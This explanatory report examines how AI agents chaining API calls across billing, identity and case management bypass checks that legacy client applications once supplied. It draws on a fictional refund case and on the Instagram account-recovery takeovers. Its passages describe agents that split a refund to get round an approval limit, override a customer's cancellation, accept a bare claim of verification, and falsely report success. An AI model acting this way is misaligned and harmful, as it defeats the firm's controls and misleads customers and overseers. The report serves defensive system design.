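# APIs as trust boundaries when AI agents chain calls across billing, identity and case management

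## Agents, business APIs and the trust boundary between them

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or an action from another. When a support worker at a telephone company clicks "refund", the program on the worker's screen sends a request to the billing system's API, and the billing system returns the money. Companies have connected their internal systems this way for decades, and the caller was nearly always ordinary software that a developer had written for the purpose. Some companies now use an AI agent as the caller, which is a program in which a language model selects at run time which calls to make, in what order and with what values. The API often stays the same, and it is unclear whether an interface built for ordinary software is safe for an agent to use.

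An API normally has a schema, a formal description of a valid request. A refund request, for example, might need a customer identifier, a positive amount and a currency code from a fixed list. The caller also sends an access token, a string of characters showing that someone has granted it access. A token usually expires after a while and has a scope, the list of the kinds of operation it permits. The receiving system rejects a request that breaks the schema or has a bad token, but it leaves many other checks to the caller, above all whether the request is for the right customer.

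A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system with different authority and so need checking. A bank has one between its public website, where anyone can type, and its ledger, which only a few programs may write to, so it has to check whatever passes from the website to the ledger.

Customer service typically draws on three kinds of system. The identity system records each customer's name, postal address, internal customer identifier and often login details. Staff use it to confirm that the person on the line is the account holder, and in many firms it also issues access tokens. The billing system holds charges, payments and card details, and it can charge, credit or refund. For each complaint, the case-management system records who reported what, what staff did about it and whether the matter is still open. Different vendors may have built the three systems,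 and sometimes little more than the customer identifier links one person's records across them.

### The agent's loop

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To turn that text into action, developers surround the model with software that connects it to its instructions, its tools and the environment in which it runs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security staff, calls this software layer a harness.

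The harness first gives the model a text containing the company's instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the values it needs. The model then writes a tool call, a short structured request that names one operation and fills in the values. The harness turns the tool call into an API call, attaches the access token and sends it. The system behind the API carries out or rejects the operation and returns a result. The harness appends the result to the text and gives the full text back to the model, which writes another tool call or a reply to the customer. This repeats until the model writes no further call or the harness reaches a limit.

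An agent's API calls depend heavily on the wording of the text it reads. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, advises developers in its technical guide to describe each tool by what it achieves, because the agent selects tools by their descriptions; "calls the billing API" is a poor description. The model also infers the values to pass in each call from the text available to it. Each result is returned as more text, which can influence the next call. OpenAI warns that retrieved documents and tool responses may shape an agent's behaviour as directly as a user's instructions do.

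A conventional client makes the same API calls from code. Its developer set the order of the calls in advance, specified what should happen if a lookup finds nobody or finds two people, and could test those branches before release. In Salesforce's example of a refund, the software fetches the order, checks whether it qualifies, requests the refund from the payment system and then updates the customer's case. Traditional automation fixes the dependencies between these steps in the program, whereas an agent's model evaluates each result and determines whether the conditions for the next step hold.

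OpenAI uses invoice processing to contrast an employee, a conventional program and an agent. All three can process an approved invoice without trouble. But suppose the work depends on a subscription to document-signing software that is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewal is a new commitment and refers the decision to a manager. The program stops because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal supports its task and attempt the payment. If the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, every component can let the payment through even though nobody in the company authorised a new contract.

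Conventional software can also make this mistake, since a careless developer can write a program that takes the first match whenever a lookup returns two. But that program will make the same mistake every time, so a tester can expose it with a single well-chosen case and a developer can fix it with one correction. An agent might ask for a date of birth in ninety-nine such cases and guess in the hundredth. Testing an agent still helps, but it only gives an estimate of how often the agent goes wrong, and that estimate may not hold if the model changes or a customer words the complaint differently.

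### Why the boundary is easy to miss

A company's developers might write a billing API for the support desk's own application, knowing that they can read the application's code or at least talk to the people who maintain it. If two customers share a name, the application shows both with their dates of birth, and a support worker chooses between them. The application only then sends the billing system a request with the chosen customer's identifier. Because the application and the worker have already determined which customer is meant, the API's developers have little reason to repeat the check.

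When an agent replaces the application, the API trusts it as it trusted the application. The company issues the agent a token much like the old one, the API accepts it, and nobody has to change the billing system. But the requests now depend on how a language model interprets text, some of it typed by a member of the public. There is now a trust boundary between the model's tool call and the API, where two trusted programs used to meet. Installing the agent does nothing to reveal this boundary, arguably because the connection works at the first attempt, and a working connection and a valid credential look like permission. According to OpenAI, a credential may give an agent access to a system without authorising everything the agent might do there.

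People who advise companies on APIs also say that agents are inheriting interfaces built for other uses. *Why Enterprise APIs Could Make or Break AI Agents* (Eddy, 2026) quotes Shari Lava of the market-research firm IDC, who says that companies are reusing a "mature but fragmented ecosystem" of APIs as the foundation for agents, and that many of those APIs were not designed even for deterministic automation. Scott Simari, a consultant interviewed for the same article, adds that agents chain actions together without the pauses that occur when people do the work. *How AI Agents Are Changing API Architecture* (Anthony, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Postman, a maker of API tools, in which 60% of respondents still designed their APIs for human consumption only. This evidence is trade opinion and a vendor's poll, and neither measures how often a wrong call has got through, but it offers a plausible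 explanation of how the APIs came to be the way they are.

### A running example

The following case and its figures are fictional. A customer writes to a firm's support chat to say that the firm has charged her £120 twice for the same thing. She also says she has moved house and gives her new address. An AI agent handles the chat and makes five API calls.

| Call | System | What the agent does |
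|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the customer | Identity | Searches by name and gets two records |
| 2. Open a case | Case management | Records a complaint about a double charge |
| 3. Refund £120 | Billing | Returns a £120 charge to the card on file |
| 4. Change the address | Identity | Replaces the old address with the new one |
| 5. Close the case | Case management | Marks the complaint as resolved |

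The first call returns two customers with the same name, and the agent picks the wrong one. She also happens to have a £120 charge on her account, so the billing system can issue the refund. After this first call, which only reads data, the agent makes four writes, i.e. calls that change a record. All four are valid: the identifier belongs to a real customer, the amount matches a real charge, the address has the right form, and the token permits each operation. But they change the records of someone who never contacted the firm. The agent then tells the original customer that it has dealt with everything.

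A support worker could make this mistake too, but an agent can go from the lookup to closing the case without anyone checking either record. The firm in the example handles 1,000 such cases a day. If the agent picked the wrong person in one case out of a thousand, it would pick a stranger's account about once a day. At one in a hundred, it would do so about ten times a day.

Salesforce's refund chain starts with the customer supplying an order number, which identifies one order. The invented case starts from a name, and much of its risk comes from that. Salesforce also tells developers never to assume that the values an agent passes are well formed, within range or of the expected type. That is sound advice, but checking for these conditions would not catch the namesake's identifier, which would meet all three.

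### How far companies use agents for this work

The largest body of direct evidence is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percentage points at most. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

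Those figures are reassuring, but Anthropic acknowledges their limits. They cover only one provider, whose own model, Claude, classified the calls, and the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand. A sample of calls also gives extra weight to work that needs many calls, such as repeated edits to a file, so customer service probably makes up a larger share of deployments than of traffic. More important for chained calls, the researchers had to analyse each call in isolation and could not reconstruct sequences. The five calls in the invented case would have appeared in such a sample as separate, unremarkable items.

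*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June. Among respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. The figures for single functions are much lower. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the same survey, 9% of respondents reported scaling agents in service operations and 10% in software engineering. However, service operations is a wide category, respondents were describing their own employers, and the figures don't measure what agents are allowed to do to an account.

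Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise puts agent deployment during 2025 in single digits across nearly all business functions. This may not be independent confirmation, because the report and Tinkoff and colleagues probably both rely on McKinsey's surveys. The report's figure for organisations using AI at all, 88%, matches the one Tinkoff and colleagues show for 2025.

It is clearer that companies are delegating more work to AI than how much they delegate now. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (August 2026) describes companies as moving towards having AI carry out work, but at very uneven speeds. Firms in the top 10% of usage generate 8.3 times as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces) per active user as typical firms. A companion piece, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, reports that the leading firms are extending agents beyond software development. OpenAI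 sells the product being measured, and the amount of text generated is at best a proxy for delegated work.

How agents are set up matters as much as how many are in use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan and colleagues, draws on 306 survey responses and 20 case studies, including insurance claims and internal customer care operations. According to the summary of its findings in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the production agents run for at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and practitioners deliberately restrict autonomy to keep their systems stable. The invented case needs five steps, so it would fit within a ten-step limit.

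The most detailed evidence on customer service is a randomised field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 service workers and 680,676 chats on the company's Taobao marketplace in August 2024. Alibaba's agent could resolve certain standardised issues by itself, and these made up less than 10% of all chats. A named worker still supervised each of these chats and could take it over, while monitoring software flagged those at risk of failing. The agent shortened the average chat and had little effect on how often customers came back about the same issue, but ratings fell substantially for the chats it was eligible to handle.

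Speed, ratings and repeat contacts are reasonable measures of service but weak evidence of whether an action reached the right account. A customer whose refund never arrived would probably get in touch again, but 43% of chats in the data led to a repeat contact within seven days, so a few more would be hard to notice. The experiment is also two years old, and Alibaba extended the agent to all its service workers the day after the experiment ended.

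## What an API checks and what it leaves to the caller

The third call in the invented case is a request to the billing system to refund £120 to a card. It carries an access token and three values: the namesake's customer identifier, the currency code GBP and the amount in pence, 12000. A typical billing API would run five checks on the request before moving any money.

| Check | Question | Result for the mistaken refund |
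|---|---|---|
| Token | Did a trusted issuer grant this token, and is it still valid? | Passes: the firm issued it to the agent |
| Scope | Does the token cover refunds? | Passes: refunds are on its list |
| Schema | Does the request have the required fields and no unknown ones? | Passes |
| Value types | Is the amount a positive whole number, and the currency a known code? | Passes |
| Rate limit | Has this caller sent too many requests in a short time? | Passes: 1,000 refunds a day is less than one a minute |

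The billing system then applies its own rules. It looks up the customer, finds a settled charge of at least £120, sends the money back to the card that paid it and returns a success response.

The token keeps out unauthorized callers, and the schema catches field names that the model has made up. But whether a refund is correct depends on who is in the chat, what they bought and what the firm charged them. Even a stricter schema can't check these facts, because a schema describes only the request.

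An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives an example of the same gap that involves no mistaken identity. A customer writes to cancel a subscription immediately. The agent, which its developers have tuned to keep customers, proposes a 15% discount and sets the cancellation field to false. The request passes because it is well formed and the discount is within the limit, even though the customer asked for the opposite. O'Reilly calls this a "compliant lie". The phrase suggests intent, but an agent that simply misread the email would produce the same request.

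### What the calling program used to supply

Many companies built their APIs as the back end of one known application. Griffiths, in *Agents Don't Replace APIs. They Expose How Weak Most APIs Already Are*, recalls working on an operation called modifyCustomer, which was meant to serve several channels. Over time it acquired fields that only one front end could fill, and it came to rely on context that existed only in that front end's sequence of screens. The API still looked universal from outside, but no other program could call it safely. One engineer's recollection can't show how common this pattern is, but it shows how a developer could read the whole schema and still miss what a safe call requires.

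The support application in the running example supplied at least six things that the three APIs never checked.

The first was the order of the steps. The application let a worker close a complaint only after the billing system had confirmed the refund. The case-management API accepts "resolved" at any time, so an agent can close the complaint and then fail to issue the refund. To prevent this, Salesforce's refund chain has a rule that the case update runs only after the payment step returns a transaction identifier. If that step times out, the case stays open. However, in Salesforce's description the agent itself halts the chain, so the rule holds only as long as the agent follows it.

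The application also enforced preconditions, the facts that must be true before an action is appropriate. It offered a refund for a double charge only when the account showed two matching charges, but the billing API will refund any settled charge. The namesake has only one charge of £120, so the old application would have stopped this refund even if a worker had opened the wrong account.

The application relied on a worker to choose between two customers' records. The API accepts either customer's identifier and does not check whether it is the right one. The application also reloaded the account just before the worker clicked "refund", so the balance was current, whereas an agent may act on a balance that it read several messages earlier.

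The application's code used to account for what a field meant, for example by converting pounds to pence. If an agent writes 120 for £120, the value passes a check for a positive whole number, but the customer receives £1.20. Addresses allow a similar mistake, because one system may use the address field for deliveries and another for the billing address that the bank checks against the card. A customer's new address has the right form for both, even if it is meant for only one.

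Before agents made these calls, a person dealt with errors. Suppose the billing system refuses any refund above £100 without a supervisor's approval. The application would display the refusal, and the worker would go to find a supervisor. An agent might read the same message and send two refunds of £60, both of which the billing system would accept.

A company can write all six into the agent's instructions, but an instruction is weaker than a check in code. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes a test at Salesforce in which an engineer gave an early refund agent "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted the phrase as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund. The engineer had used no special technique to defeat the model's safeguards. The model relied on a plausible reading of a sentence when the process needed a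 yes or no from the identity system.

### How security catalogues describe the problem

Software engineers knew about this weakness long before they connected language models to APIs. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software flaws kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists it as *CWE-602*, client-side enforcement of server-side security. The entry describes a server that "relies on the client to implement a mechanism that is intended to ...".

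MITRE's main example resembles the fourth call in the running case. A server accepts two commands, one that authenticates a user and one that changes a user's address. The official client sends the second only if the first succeeds. The server relies on this sequence and does not check that the username in the address change belongs to the person who has just logged in. An attacker can therefore remove the authentication step from the client and change anybody's address. MITRE recommends repeating every client-side security check on the server.

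The entry assumes an attacker who tampers with the client. In the running example, the firm itself has replaced the old client with one that doesn't reliably perform the checks, so they can be missed without any tampering. Anyone who can type into the chat can also influence what the new client does without touching its code. This weakens another of MITRE's suggestions, strong authentication to ensure that input comes from a trusted source, because the agent is a trusted source with a genuine token and still sends the wrong customer identifier.

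O'Reilly reports that attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts through Meta's account-recovery process, which relied partly on an AI system. The attackers asked for password reset links at email addresses they controlled, and the system sent the links because no later step checked that the address belonged to the account. O'Reilly says the model followed its instructions and attributes the failure to the missing check.

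The second catalogue comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks. Its API list dates from 2023 and still appears to be current, since WSO2's *OWASP API Security Top 10*, a software company's guide for its developers, uses it alongside OWASP's general list of 2025. The sixth entry, API6:2023, is "unrestricted access to sensitive business flows". An endpoint (the address at which an API offers an operation) is vulnerable if it exposes such a flow without appropriately restricting access, according to OWASP's text as reproduced in ThreatX's *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* (2024). OWASP's examples are a buyer who takes all the stock of a scarce product to resell it, a script that floods a site with posts, and someone who reserves every available time slot.

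This entry fits the refund case only in part. OWASP addresses excessive use, and as A10 Networks' *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* explains, attackers cause the harm by automating legitimate functions at scale. One refund to the wrong person is not excessive. In both cases, though, every request is acceptable by itself, and the damage is visible only to someone who considers the whole flow. Some security vendors read the entry more broadly. Vercara's *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* includes controls that enforce the correct order of steps, and ThreatX sells a product that can block a ticket purchase from a visitor who never selected a concert and a seat. That reading would cover a refund without an eligibility check, but it goes further than the text ThreatX quotes. The list's first entry, on whether a caller may act on a particular record, is closer to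 the namesake's case and concerns the authorization of values.

### Stale state and the version check

Suppose the agent has found the right customer. The firm charged her £240 for something that cost £120, so her account is £120 in credit. She has also phoned, and a support worker is handling the same complaint.

| Time | Event | Credit | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads the account | £120 | 7 |
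| 10:00:20 | The support worker refunds £120 | £0 | 8 |
| 10:00:45 | The agent requests a refund of £120, on condition that the version is still 7 | £0 | 8 |

Without the condition, the request would pass every check and the billing system would refund the remaining £120 charge as well, so the customer would have paid nothing. The account had changed after the agent read it, 25 seconds before the agent acted.

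A version check prevents a caller from changing an account based on an outdated read. The billing system stores a version number with each account and increases it at every change. A caller receives the number when it reads the account and sends it back with any later write. The system makes the change only if that number matches the current one. It must compare and write in a single indivisible operation, or another change could happen between the two steps. HTTP, the protocol that most web APIs use, has a standard form of this check. The server labels each version of a record with an "ETag", the caller returns the label in an "If-Match" header, and the server responds with error 412 if the record has changed.

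Conventional programs need this protection too, but they often write only a fraction of a second after they read. With an agent, the gap also includes the time the model takes to produce each call and the time the customer takes to answer a question, which may be an hour. The old balance also stays in the text that the model reads at each turn, and nothing marks it as out of date.

Security researchers call the flaw "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested agents for it on a benchmark of 66 tasks and tried three defences: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the integrity of the state, and combining successive tools into one to shorten the time between them. Together, the three reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field. *Atomicity for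 Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate web pages, where the page can change between when an agent picks a button and when it clicks.

A version check in the billing system runs whether or not the model detects the change, so it should stop the late write every time. But an agent can respond to the refusal by fetching the new number and resending the same refund without rechecking the balance. The number also covers only one record in one system, so a colleague's note in the case-management system saying "refund agreed by phone" wouldn't change it. If the firm keeps one number for the whole account, a harmless change, such as a new marketing preference, will block a legitimate refund. The check also doesn't catch a mix-up with the namesake, whose record may be up to date.

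### Moving the checks into the interface

An agent won't reliably supply the missing guarantees, but a firm can build them into the systems that receive its calls. One way is to offer a single endpoint for each business action, such as "settle a double charge", instead of many raw operations that the agent must combine. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of finding a customer who complained last week and scheduling a follow-up, which might involve five endpoints. It recommends one tool for the whole task, with ordinary code making the five calls. The foundation also says that agents fail more than half the time on chains of six or more calls, but it cites only "multiple benchmarks", so the figure is weak evidence.

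Salesforce seems to advise the opposite. Its guide recommends giving each action a single responsibility, because an action that creates a billing account and also sends a confirmation email is harder to retry and test. But when a task needs several back-end systems, the guide recommends that the agent make one call to MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration product, which calls the other systems and returns a single response. A firm can follow both recommendations by combining only the steps that depend on one another. For example, it would combine refunding a double charge with closing the complaint about it, but keep an address change separate because it doesn't depend on either step.

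The server can also enforce preconditions. A guide from freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, recommends giving each record explicit states, such as draft, submitted and approved, and returning the permitted next actions with every response. A case-management system built this way would refuse to mark a double-charge complaint "resolved" unless the request contained a refund identifier that the billing system recognised. For refunds, deletions and transfers, the guide suggests that the caller first create an intent, which changes nothing, and then confirm it. Other software or a person can inspect the refund between the two steps. The second step adds little if the agent confirms its own intent, because a model that has picked the wrong customer will probably confirm that choice.

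Error messages need the same care, because the model reads them and decides what to do next. Salesforce distinguishes three reactions to a failure: ask the user for a correction, retry with different values, or stop and log the failure for a person to review. A bare error code 400, which means only that the request was bad, gives the model no basis for choosing. "Invalid date range: endDate cannot precede startDate" does. The freeCodeCamp guide recommends a fixed machine-readable code for each type of error, with a statement of whether a retry is appropriate. Otherwise an agent might treat a permanent conflict as a temporary fault and repeat the call indefinitely. (A retry that might duplicate a payment also needs an idempotency key.)

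A detailed error message can help an agent get around a limit. "Refunds above £100 need approval" is all an honest developer needs to know, but an agent trying to finish its task could infer from it that two refunds of £60 would go through. The firm can add "stop and refer this case to a supervisor" to the message, but the model may not follow that instruction. A more dependable fix is to have the billing system add up all refunds on the same charge before it applies the limit.

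### Fixed workflows with room for the model

A firm may not be able to change its APIs, particularly if it bought them from a vendor. It can instead put a fixed workflow between the agent and the APIs. Ordinary software then makes the calls in a set order, and the model handles only the steps that need interpretation.

The OpenAPI Initiative, an industry body, publishes Arazzo, a standard format for describing such workflows. Arazzo sets out the order in which to call API endpoints, which the Initiative's better-known format, OpenAPI, describes individually. Version 1.1 of Arazzo came out in May 2026, according to *Arazzo Goes Cross-Protocol* (Davies, 2026). Under the OpenAPI Initiative's *The Arazzo Specification v1.1.0*, a workflow has typed inputs and an ordered list of steps. Each step names an operation, the values to send, the criteria for success and the outputs to keep. A later step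 can refer directly to an earlier output, so the customer identifier from the lookup would go into the refund request without the model retyping it. A workflow can also specify how to respond to particular errors. In an example from the OpenAPI Initiative's *Announcing Arazzo Specification 1.1*, an invalid token triggers a separate workflow to refresh it, with at most three retries.

A fixed order of calls also does not guarantee that a workflow will choose the right record. The specification's own example logs a user into a pet shop, requests a list of available animals and buys the first one, or ends if the list is empty. That may be harmless in a pet shop, but a refund workflow with the same logic would always refund the first of two customers with the same name. The lookup's only success criterion is that the server returns code 200, the ordinary code for a request that worked, so a list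 of two customers would satisfy it. The firm has to add a check for exactly one match to the workflow itself.

An Arazzo document is also only a description. A program has to execute it, and an agent that still has a token for the raw billing operations can bypass the workflow. Anthony (2026), in *Why AI Agents Need Deterministic API Workflows*, reports on a 2025 conference talk by Kilcommins, who co-wrote the specification. Kilcommins proposes that the agent find the right workflow and pass it to a deterministic layer for execution. The standard doesn't yet provide for handing a step in the middle of a workflow to a person or an agent, or for loops such as "ask for the order number until the customer gives a valid one". Both are on the OpenAPI Initiative's roadmap.

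Salesforce has built a system that mixes steps controlled by code with steps left to the model. Mui describes a graph in which each node is a task, such as verifying identity or authorising a refund, and each connection is a permitted transition. Ordinary code controls some of these transitions. The refund workflow goes to the identity node first and can leave it only when a verification function returns success, so the "very verified email" does not get the customer past that node. Within a node, the model can reason and phrase its questions freely. Mui's rule is to ask how much subjective judgement each step can tolerate. Deciding whether the customer has been verified should involve none, while the wording of a friendly request for an order number can be left almost entirely to the model.

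The design fixes the specific flaw that Salesforce's engineer found. However, Mui is describing his own company's product and reports no error rates with or without the graph. A gate also depends on the function behind it, so if the verification function accepts a name and a postcode, anyone who knows both can pass.

Fixed workflows reduce flexibility, which is much of the reason for using an agent. Mui concedes that rigid decision trees break as soon as a customer phrases something in a way the designers did not anticipate. His graph reduces this problem because the model can interpret unexpected wording inside a node, but the model can't create a transition that the designers left out. Suppose the customer wants the duplicate £120 credited to her next bill instead of refunded to her card. An agent without a fixed workflow could look for a credit operation and use it, but a workflow that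 allows only refunds must either push her towards a refund or pass her to a person. If the firm's workflows covered 80% of its 1,000 daily cases, support workers would still have to handle the other 200, which would tend to be the unusual ones.

The firm also has to maintain the workflows. Each new product or refund rule may require changes to several of them, and this work grows with the number of systems. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a future in which agents work across hundreds or thousands of tools. Nobody could write a workflow for every useful sequence of calls across that many tools. Fixed workflows therefore make most sense for common, costly actions such as refunds, and least sense for reading and research, where a mistake usually wastes only time.

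### The five calls as one operation

The firm in the running example could replace its five calls with a single server-side operation, "settle double charge". The agent sends the customer's name and date of birth as she typed them, the order number and, if she has moved, her new address. Ordinary code on the server then does the following:

1. It searches the identity system and stops unless exactly one customer matches.
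2. It looks for two charges for the same order and the same amount, neither of them refunded, and stops if it can't find them.
3. It opens a case.
4. It refunds one of the two charges in full, provided the account's version has not changed since step 2.
5. It replaces the address, if the agent sent one.
6. It closes the case once the billing system has confirmed the refund.

In the original story the agent had only a name. The new operation would reject a request without a date of birth, so the agent would have to ask for one. The agent would also never see the two records, so it could not choose between them. If the wrong customer got through step 1, step 2 would stop the refund, because the namesake has only one £120 charge. The address change comes later in the sequence, so it would not happen either.

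| Error in the five-call version | With one operation |
|---|---|
| The agent closes the case without a refund | Vanishes: code fixes the order |
| The agent refunds a charge that has no duplicate | Vanishes: the server looks for both charges |
| The agent writes pounds where the API expects pence | Vanishes: the server takes the amount from the charge |
| A colleague has already refunded the charge | Vanishes: the server checks the refunds and the version |
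| The agent picks one of two namesakes | Mostly vanishes: an ambiguous search stops the operation |
| Someone else supplies the customer's details | Remains: matching details do not prove identity |
| The agent confuses the old address with the new one | Remains: both are valid addresses |
| The refund succeeds but the address change fails | Remains, but server code now has to deal with it |
| The agent gives the customer a false account of the result | Remains |

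The API can prevent errors that a rule can detect from the firm's own records. The errors that remain mostly depend on what the customer meant, which the server has no record of, or who she is, for which it often has only weak evidence. A few errors can be prevented only if the firm defines its terms well. Two £120 charges a month apart may be an ordinary subscription, so the rule in step 2 requires the same order number on both. A support worker would have made that distinction without thinking, but now somebody has to write it down. If they get it wrong, the server will repeat the mistake in every similar case.

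The address change fits poorly in this operation because a customer whose double charge the server can't confirm also can't update her address. And someone who learns enough about another person's order to trigger a refund can redirect that person's post in the same request. Following Salesforce's advice on single responsibilities, the firm would do better to give the address change its own operation, with a stricter proof of identity.

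### New interfaces or established principles

Writers on APIs disagree about whether agents need a new type of interface. Anthropic argues that they do, because a tool is a contract between a deterministic system and a non-deterministic agent. A weather function does the same thing every time a program calls it, but an agent asked about umbrellas might call the function, answer from general knowledge or ask where the user is. It may also misunderstand how the tool works. Anthropic concludes that developers should design tools specifically for agents instead of writing them like APIs for other developers. In Anthony's article, Kilcommins makes the related point that a company that wraps 100 endpoints as tools and hands them to an agent probably won't get the results it wants. The article cites a benchmark by the firm Orbital in which accuracy fell as low as 30% when models had 300 endpoints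 to choose from.

Griffiths disagrees, arguing that agents expose weaknesses many APIs always had, such as vague names, loose schemas and a dependence on hidden sequence. Human developers compensated for these with local knowledge and testing. Chehab, who runs security and IT at Postman, goes further in SiliconANGLE's *Weak API controls are one of the biggest threats* (2026). He argues that agents need no new security principles, only proper implementation of the proven ones, including an inventory of APIs, validation of every field, narrow permissions and monitoring. Postman has a commercial interest in that advice, and Chehab gives neither a source nor the institution's name for the one incident he cites, a $2.3 million wire fraud in 2024. Nordic APIs' *How LLMs Are Breaking the API Contract (And Why That Matters)* also holds that existing best practices still apply, and freeCodeCamp's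 guide calls design for agents "in most respects, disciplined API design".

The two sides disagree largely because they have different failures in mind. Anthropic and Kilcommins are mainly concerned with an agent that selects the wrong tool or can't complete a task. Clearer descriptions and fewer, larger tools plausibly help with that, and an API that works well for a conventional program may offer neither. Chehab and Griffiths are more concerned with what happens when a wrong call arrives, which the older principles address better. Version checks, server-side preconditions and MITRE's advice to repeat the client's checks apply to any caller, and they would have caught most of the errors in the table.

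But applying "proven principles" has to mean more than keeping the checks that most companies already have. Chehab's validation of every field would have let the refund to the namesake through. To stop it, the server would have had to establish the facts itself instead of depending on its client. Companies could neglect that principle with little harm while they wrote the client themselves and a person used it. Applying it now means finding every rule that exists only in the old application's screens or in its users' habits. For an API like Griffiths's modifyCustomer, that could take longer than building a new interface.

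## Permission to use a tool and permission for a particular call

The firm in the running case had allowed its agent to issue refunds, but nobody had approved a refund of this amount to this customer. The billing system treated the general permission as approval for this particular refund. Programmers ran into this confusion long before language models existed.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The story is true apart from some inessential details. Users could run a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One user named the billing file to receive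 the debugging output. The operating system checked only that the compiler held the licence, so it let the compiler overwrite the file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not mark which one applied to a particular write. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority leads it to use that authority on their behalf.

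Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. If the compiler refused every file in the system directory, it would block people with a good reason to write there, and a list of forbidden names would need an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare tried a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's answer is the "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

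A refund agent resembles Hardy's compiler because its token reaches every customer's account, while the person in the chat has a claim on only one. Like the file name given to the compiler, the customer identifier in the tool call points to an account without proving that anyone is entitled to it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the failure as an agent accessing a resource for a user when the agent has permission for it and the user does not. In its example, an employee asks for everybody's salary and receives the list because the agent can read the personnel database.

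The problem is harder with agents than with the compiler. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the decision to act now depends on a model's probabilistic reading of text, and a hostile request may arrive inside an e-mail or a tool's response instead of as an explicit command. The problem can also occur without a hostile request, as in the running case, where an honest customer triggers a refund and an address change on her namesake's account, over which she has no rights.

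### Two kinds of permission

Capability gating means deciding in advance which operations an agent may use. A firm does this when it leaves the refund tool off the agent's list, or issues a token whose scope excludes refunds. (In Hardy's older usage, each capability covered one particular file.) Per-call authorization means deciding whether to allow a particular call, given its values and the person it is for. The firm can set the agent's capabilities once, during setup, but it has to check every call.

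A schema can't establish whether a particular call is permitted either. Suppose customer identifiers are eight-digit numbers and the firm has 200,000 customers. The schema accepts any of 100 million numbers, and the billing system's account lookup narrows these to 200,000. The customer in the chat owns one of them, and neither check tests whether the call uses that one.

Limiting which tools an agent can use is worthwhile, because an agent without a refund tool can't refund the wrong person. But these limits help least with the operations a firm most needs to control, since an agent that handles double charges has to be able to issue refunds.

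### The Meta account-recovery case

The Instagram takeovers mentioned earlier are the best-documented failure of this kind in 2026. Instagram's owner, Meta, announced an AI support assistant in December 2025 and began rolling it out in March with the ability to "resolve account issues from start to finish", according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). People locked out of their accounts could ask the assistant to email them a link for setting a new password.

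In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, Meta says that the support tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path, which failed to compare the address a person supplied with the one on record. Whoever received the link could set a password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to a phone.

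The process included one check, a one-time code that the assistant sent to the new address before the reset (Krebs on Security, 2026). O'Reilly points out that such a code confirms only that someone controls the address, not that they own the account. The attackers controlled the new address, so they passed the check.

Some reports date the attack to April and others to the end of May. The Maine filing, reproduced in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), lists separate dates for the breach, 17 April, and for Meta's discovery of it, 31 May, so the attackers had about six weeks. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) also treats the April date as that of the first unauthorised access.

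The start and end of that period are both a little uncertain. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that people on the messaging service Telegram had discussed the flaw since March. Meta's letter says that the company disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks. But The Next Web reports that more users lost access on 2 June, a day after a Meta spokesman had called the problem fixed. It also reports that people on Telegram claimed the method still worked. Some of the users who lost access may have only then noticed earlier takeovers.

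The Maine filing lists 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. It counts only users whose password was reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls the count an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, in the newsletter *this week in security*, mistakenly gives the figure as "at least 20,225".

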